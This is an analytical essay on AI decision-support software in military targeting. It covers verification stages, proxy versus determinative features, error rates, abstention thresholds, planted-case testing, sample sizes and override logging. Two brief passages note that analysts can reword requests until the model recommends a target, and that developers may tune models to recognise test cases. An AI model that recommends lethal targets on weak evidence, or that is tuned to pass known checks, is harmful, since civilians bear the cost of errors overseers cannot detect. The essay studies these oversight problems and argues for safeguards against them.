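A commander has to judge whether looking again is feasible, but lack of time is not always an excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if a military chooses a faster way of finding targets, it cannot use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipped precautions. On that view, a headquarters that uses Maven to list 1,000 targets in a day cannot excuse a failure to check them by saying it had no time.

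Some weapons can already abort an attack by themselves. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that Sari discusses, circles over an area, searches for signals that match a library of enemy radars, and dives at the source. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack. Stopping an attack is harder for decision-support software, because its recommendation may have passed through an analyst, a commander and a pilot. A retraction has to reach all of them before the pilot releases the weapon.

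### Wolf's stages of verification

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage of choosing a target. Wolf uses the reported account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that it is accurate. The stages are:

1. Legal qualification: people decide which kinds of person or object they may lawfully attack, such as members of an armed group.
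2. Method: they choose how to classify individuals, for example with analysts alone or with analysts and software.
3. Features: they choose the signs that will count as evidence of membership.
4. Classification: the software applies those signs, and a person accepts or rejects the result.
5. Identification and location: forces establish that the person at a certain place is the one they classified.

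A confidence threshold at the classification stage would not prevent mistakes made at other stages. One such mistake led NATO forces to strike the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, believing it was a different building.

Doubt also accumulates from stage to stage. If software assigns a 95% probability that a man is a fighter, and a 95% probability that he is the man in a particular house, the chance that both are true is only about 90%, assuming the errors are independent. To reach 98% overall, each stage would need about 99%. A military that sets a threshold for classification alone will overestimate how likely it is to strike the right person.

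Wolf also distinguishes legally determinative features from proxy features. A determinative feature, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, makes something a lawful target, while a proxy only tends to accompany such a feature. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the armed forces, not because of their clothes. Uniforms are an excellent proxy where armies enforce wearing them, but many armed groups wear none, so analysts have to combine much weaker signs.

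In Wolf's example, someone who shows all ten weak signs has a 90% chance of being a target, and someone who shows nine might have an 80% chance. Lowering the threshold therefore means treating people who lack some of the signs as targets. Keeping it high has a military drawback, because real fighters don't all show the same signs. If only half of them show all ten, a rule that requires all ten will miss the other half.

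For the truck at dusk, the long load and the nearby depot are proxies, while the rockets would be determinative. The software should show the analyst which kind of feature produced the score. It could also withhold any recommendation based only on proxies until a sensor detects the rockets.

Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, so the error rate affects what the law requires. Halving an error rate of 20% prevents 100 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations, while halving a rate of 1% prevents five. A military that has never measured its error rate can't weigh a precaution's benefit against its disadvantage, so Wolf lists measuring the rate as the first possible precaution when software relies on proxies. If the rate is extremely high and reviewers fail to correct the errors, the attacks may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

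Any rule based on this idea has to define the error rate carefully. Wolf sometimes uses "rate of false positives" for the share of civilians whom the software marks, and sometimes for the share of its marks that are wrong. In the earlier example of a village with ten fighters, the first figure was 5% and the second about 85%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a 5% rate even though most of the software's marks were wrong.

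### Whether software can verify a particular target

Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one assessed. The duty concerns a specific person or object, so knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object on the screen is a launcher rather than a lorry.

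The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. For autonomous weapons, it wants users to assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon. Sari replies that no specific target exists at that point, so the ICRC's position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. Sari concludes that a machine may do all the verification if it is capable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian cost, but that people must take part where they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine.

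Sari argues persuasively against a categorical ban on delegation, but leaves engineers the hardest question, which is whether a machine is capable enough. The confidence scores of the Air Force's experimental program stayed high when most of its answers were wrong, so it would have passed many confidence thresholds without being able to verify anything. Engineers have to test a machine's capability in the conditions where the military will use it.

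A high match score is also better evidence for some types of target than for others. The Harpy detects the radar signal that defines its target category, while the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, recognises targets by their learned appearance, a proxy that a decoy can copy.

Sari also discusses programming a weapon to break off an attack whenever it detects a risk to nearby civilians. This removes the need to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but makes the weapon much less useful. Avoiding all damage to civilian property would be even harder.

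### The objection that numbers displace judgement

Dorsey (2026) warns in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* that over-reliance on computational models may displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Taylor Woodcock concluded that current systems cannot make the value judgements involved, as summarised in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023). Gunneflo and Noll (2023) suggest in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* that the software still appeals to militaries because proportionality and AI decision support both build on cost-benefit analysis.

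American forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. It was meant to send difficult decisions up the chain of command, but critics argue that commanders could come to treat deaths below the limit as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018. A confidence threshold could have a similar effect if officers read a score of 0.98 as permission to strike. The threshold also depends on a value judgement, because someone must assign a penalty to killing a builder before Chow's rule can produce 0.98.

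One reply is that identification and proportionality are different questions. Whether the truck carries rockets is a question of fact, so a test can measure how often a model gets such cases right. No comparable test can show whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) points out that the law also requires attackers to consider indirect and delayed effects, which a 99% identification does not measure. A threshold that only controls whether a case reaches a commander leaves the proportionality judgement to people.

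Defenders can also point out that human judgement is uncertain and harder to measure than a model's. The drone crew at Uruzgan changed reports of children to "possible children" without using any number. Testers can run a model on the same 1,000 images before and after a change, but an officer remembers the images, gets tired and may behave differently when observed. This is an advantage for the model only if someone measures its errors, however, and the public still has no figures for how well Maven's confidence matches its accuracy.

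This defence is also weaker at scale, because a hundred copies of one model will make the same mistake on the same image, whereas the mistakes of a hundred officers are likely to differ somewhat. Dorsey's concern is therefore a good reason to limit how the software uses its score. The software could use the score to withhold weak cases but hide the score on cases that pass, so that the commander has to examine the evidence and write down a reason before approving an attack.

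### The objection to evidence about groups

A high probability can also come from facts about a group rather than observation of the individual member. If 95 of every 100 trucks leaving a certain depot at night carry rockets, the next truck to leave has a 95% chance of carrying them, even though nobody has looked at its load. Now suppose half the trucks on a road carry rockets, and a thermal camera that is right 95% of the time detects rockets on one of them. The probability is again 95%, but many people would be more willing to act on the camera's detection. Legal philosophers have long debated courtroom versions of this problem.

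One explanation for the difference is that the camera's reading depends on this truck's load. If the truck had been carrying pipes, the camera would probably have given a different reading, but the figure for the depot would have stayed the same.

The cases Sari reviews support requiring individual evidence. Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of the civilian whom forces wanted to attack. In Dragomir Milošević's case, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to infer whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. The American rule that being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target has the same basis.

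However, every identification relies on generalisations. A uniform is evidence only because most people who wear one are soldiers, and the camera's 95% figure comes from tests on other trucks. Ignoring group figures can also make identification worse, because a camera alarm is much weaker evidence that a truck carries rockets in a district where almost none do. Group evidence is therefore a reasonable starting point, but that does not make it sufficient for an attack.

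A workable rule would let group traits raise or lower the probability that someone is a fighter, but would also require at least one observation that would probably have been different if the person were a civilian. Frequent phone changes would not meet that requirement in wartime Gaza, where civilians also changed phones often. Overhearing a man discuss his role in Hamas's military wing, as some Israeli officers required, usually would. The rule would let some fighters escape because nobody had observed them closely enough.

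### Exercises with known answers

To test abstention, a military needs cases whose answers the testers know but the users do not. Human Rights Watch notes that formal methods of checking software are hard to apply to AI, so developers rely on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture. Data from one war may also be a poor test for another. Because verified wartime cases are scarce, testers can plant their own among the ordinary work of an exercise.

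| Planted case | Correct response | Weakness a wrong response would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic decoy launcher beside a house | Withhold until another type of sensor confirms it | The model relies on appearance |
| School in a former barracks | Withhold and mark as protected | The software does not check public maps or recent images |
| Ten-year-old record of a naval store | Withhold as out of date | The confidence score ignores the age of the evidence |
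| Truck with a covered load | Withhold and name the missing fact | The model guesses |
| The same truck with rockets uncovered | Recommend | The model abstains too readily |

The pair of trucks matters because software that always abstained would pass the first four tests. Testers should also change the cases each time, or developers may tune the model to recognise them.

The exercise has to include the people who use the software, working first at a normal pace and then with a quota and far less time. If the software withholds 95 of 100 planted civilian objects but hurried officers restore 40 of them to the target list, the software and officers together have kept only 55 off it. Testing the software alone would have given a result of 95%.

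Results should include coverage, the share of cases in which the model makes a recommendation, alongside the error rate. A model with a 1% error rate might be excellent, or it might recommend only the few targets that any analyst would recognise. Results also need adjusting for the mix of cases expected in use, because a model that does well on equal numbers of rocket carriers and civilian trucks can get most of its recommendations wrong where rocket carriers are rare.

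### How many recommendations to check

If a model's true error rate is 1%, the chance that n recommendations in a row are all correct is 0.99^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 299

So about 300 recommendations without a single error are enough. If testers want to allow for some errors, they need more cases.

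| Errors allowed | Recommendations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The error-free test needs fewer cases, but it often fails models that meet the requirement. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22% of the time. Testers may therefore prefer a longer test that allows some errors, but they have to choose it in advance. If a model with a 1% error rate can retake the error-free test with fresh cases, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

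Cases on which the model abstains do not count towards the 299. If it makes a recommendation in one case out of four, testers need nearly 1,200 cases. As with calibration, they need a fresh, representative sample after each retraining and for each new set of conditions. A sample of only decoys would measure resistance to decoys, not the overall error rate.

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free recommendations. A military might reasonably want that much evidence before a campaign with thousands of targets.

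### Logs of overrides and threshold changes

The software has to record every threshold change made during a war, with the old and new values, the time, the reason and the name of the officer who approved it, because a test before the war cannot show how commanders will change the software once it starts. It should also record changes to the definition of a target.

The most useful figure to calculate from the log is the number of recommendations that the original settings would have withheld. If a command lowers its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 and the software recommends 200 more people as targets, inspectors can check a sample of those 200 separately, since an overall error rate would mix them with higher-scoring cases.

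For each override, the log should record what the software withheld, why, and what new evidence the officer had. That evidence should resolve the doubt about identification, as in "second drone saw rockets", so an entry like "operational need" is not enough. Inspectors should also look for cases that staff closed and re-entered in different words, because an analyst can avoid an override by rewording a request until the model recommends a target.

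A low override rate may mean that officers respect the software's abstentions, or that they have lowered the threshold so far that the software rarely abstains. Likewise, if reviewers never reject a recommendation, the model may be very accurate or the reviewers may not be checking. Inspectors can tell which by planting errors, because they know how many the reviewers should have caught.

Blanchard and Bruun note that states already broadly accept audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents as safeguards for autonomous weapons, and consider them relevant to decision-support systems too. To protect the log from people it might embarrass, an inspector outside the targeting unit should hold a copy that the unit cannot edit. Much of the log would have to stay secret during a war, but a military could still publish totals, such as how many times commanders lowered a threshold.

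### What existing proposals and rules require

Policy proposals for targeting software pay much more attention to human control than to abstention.

| Source | Main proposal or rule | Must targeting software be able to abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and Bruun | Consider separate international talks, apply lessons from autonomous weapons, and fund research | No |
| ICRC, as Sari and Blanchard and Bruun describe its position | Keep legal judgements with people, and legally review software that influences the use of weapons | Not in the positions they describe |
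| Human Rights Watch | Suspend the use of AI as a basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist | No, though recommendations would stop |
| Article 36 | Halt AI-driven target recommendations until international rules exist | No, though recommendations would stop |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Test weapons realistically, and make them stop or consult an operator outside set limits | Only weapons, and not specifically for doubt |

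Blanchard and Bruun write that efforts to reduce risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard wrong outputs. This relies on the user to notice the error, whereas abstention would keep a doubtful recommendation from reaching the user.

The ICRC wants states to legally review decision-support software that is part of a weapon or influences how forces use weapons. Additional Protocol I requires such reviews for new weapons, but it is unclear how far this covers software that only gives advice. The ICRC's proposal would not directly require abstention, but it would give reviewers an opportunity to do so by asking for evidence that the software withholds doubtful targets.

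In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), the British campaign group Article 36 calls for a halt. It wants rules that prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, make systems traceable, and let people refuse the use of their personal data. Human Rights Watch sets similar conditions for lifting the moratorium it calls for, and adds that the software's speed and scale must not exceed what users can mentally handle.

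A halt does not depend on a reliable confidence score, and it would remove the temptation to lower a threshold when headquarters wants more targets. But it would not correct errors that people have already made, such as the outdated military label at Minab. The "primary basis" of a decision is also not always clear. If Maven recommended the school because of that label, the software and the officers who compiled the database both contributed to the choice.

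American policy comes closest to requiring abstention, but Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version Sari cites, governs autonomy in weapon systems. It requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the commander's limits on time, area and other conditions must end the attack or request further input from an operator. A commander could make a minimum confidence one of those limits, though the directive does not require this. Software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

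The June 2026 draft from international talks on autonomous weapons leaves a similar gap. It calls for appropriate human judgement and control, a phrase several delegations found too vague, and Sari points out that it does not specify which tasks a machine may perform.

A government can require abstention without waiting for those talks. Poland and the other countries now buying targeting software could require in their contracts that the software withhold doubtful targets, show the reason, log every override and pass a test with planted cases after each update.
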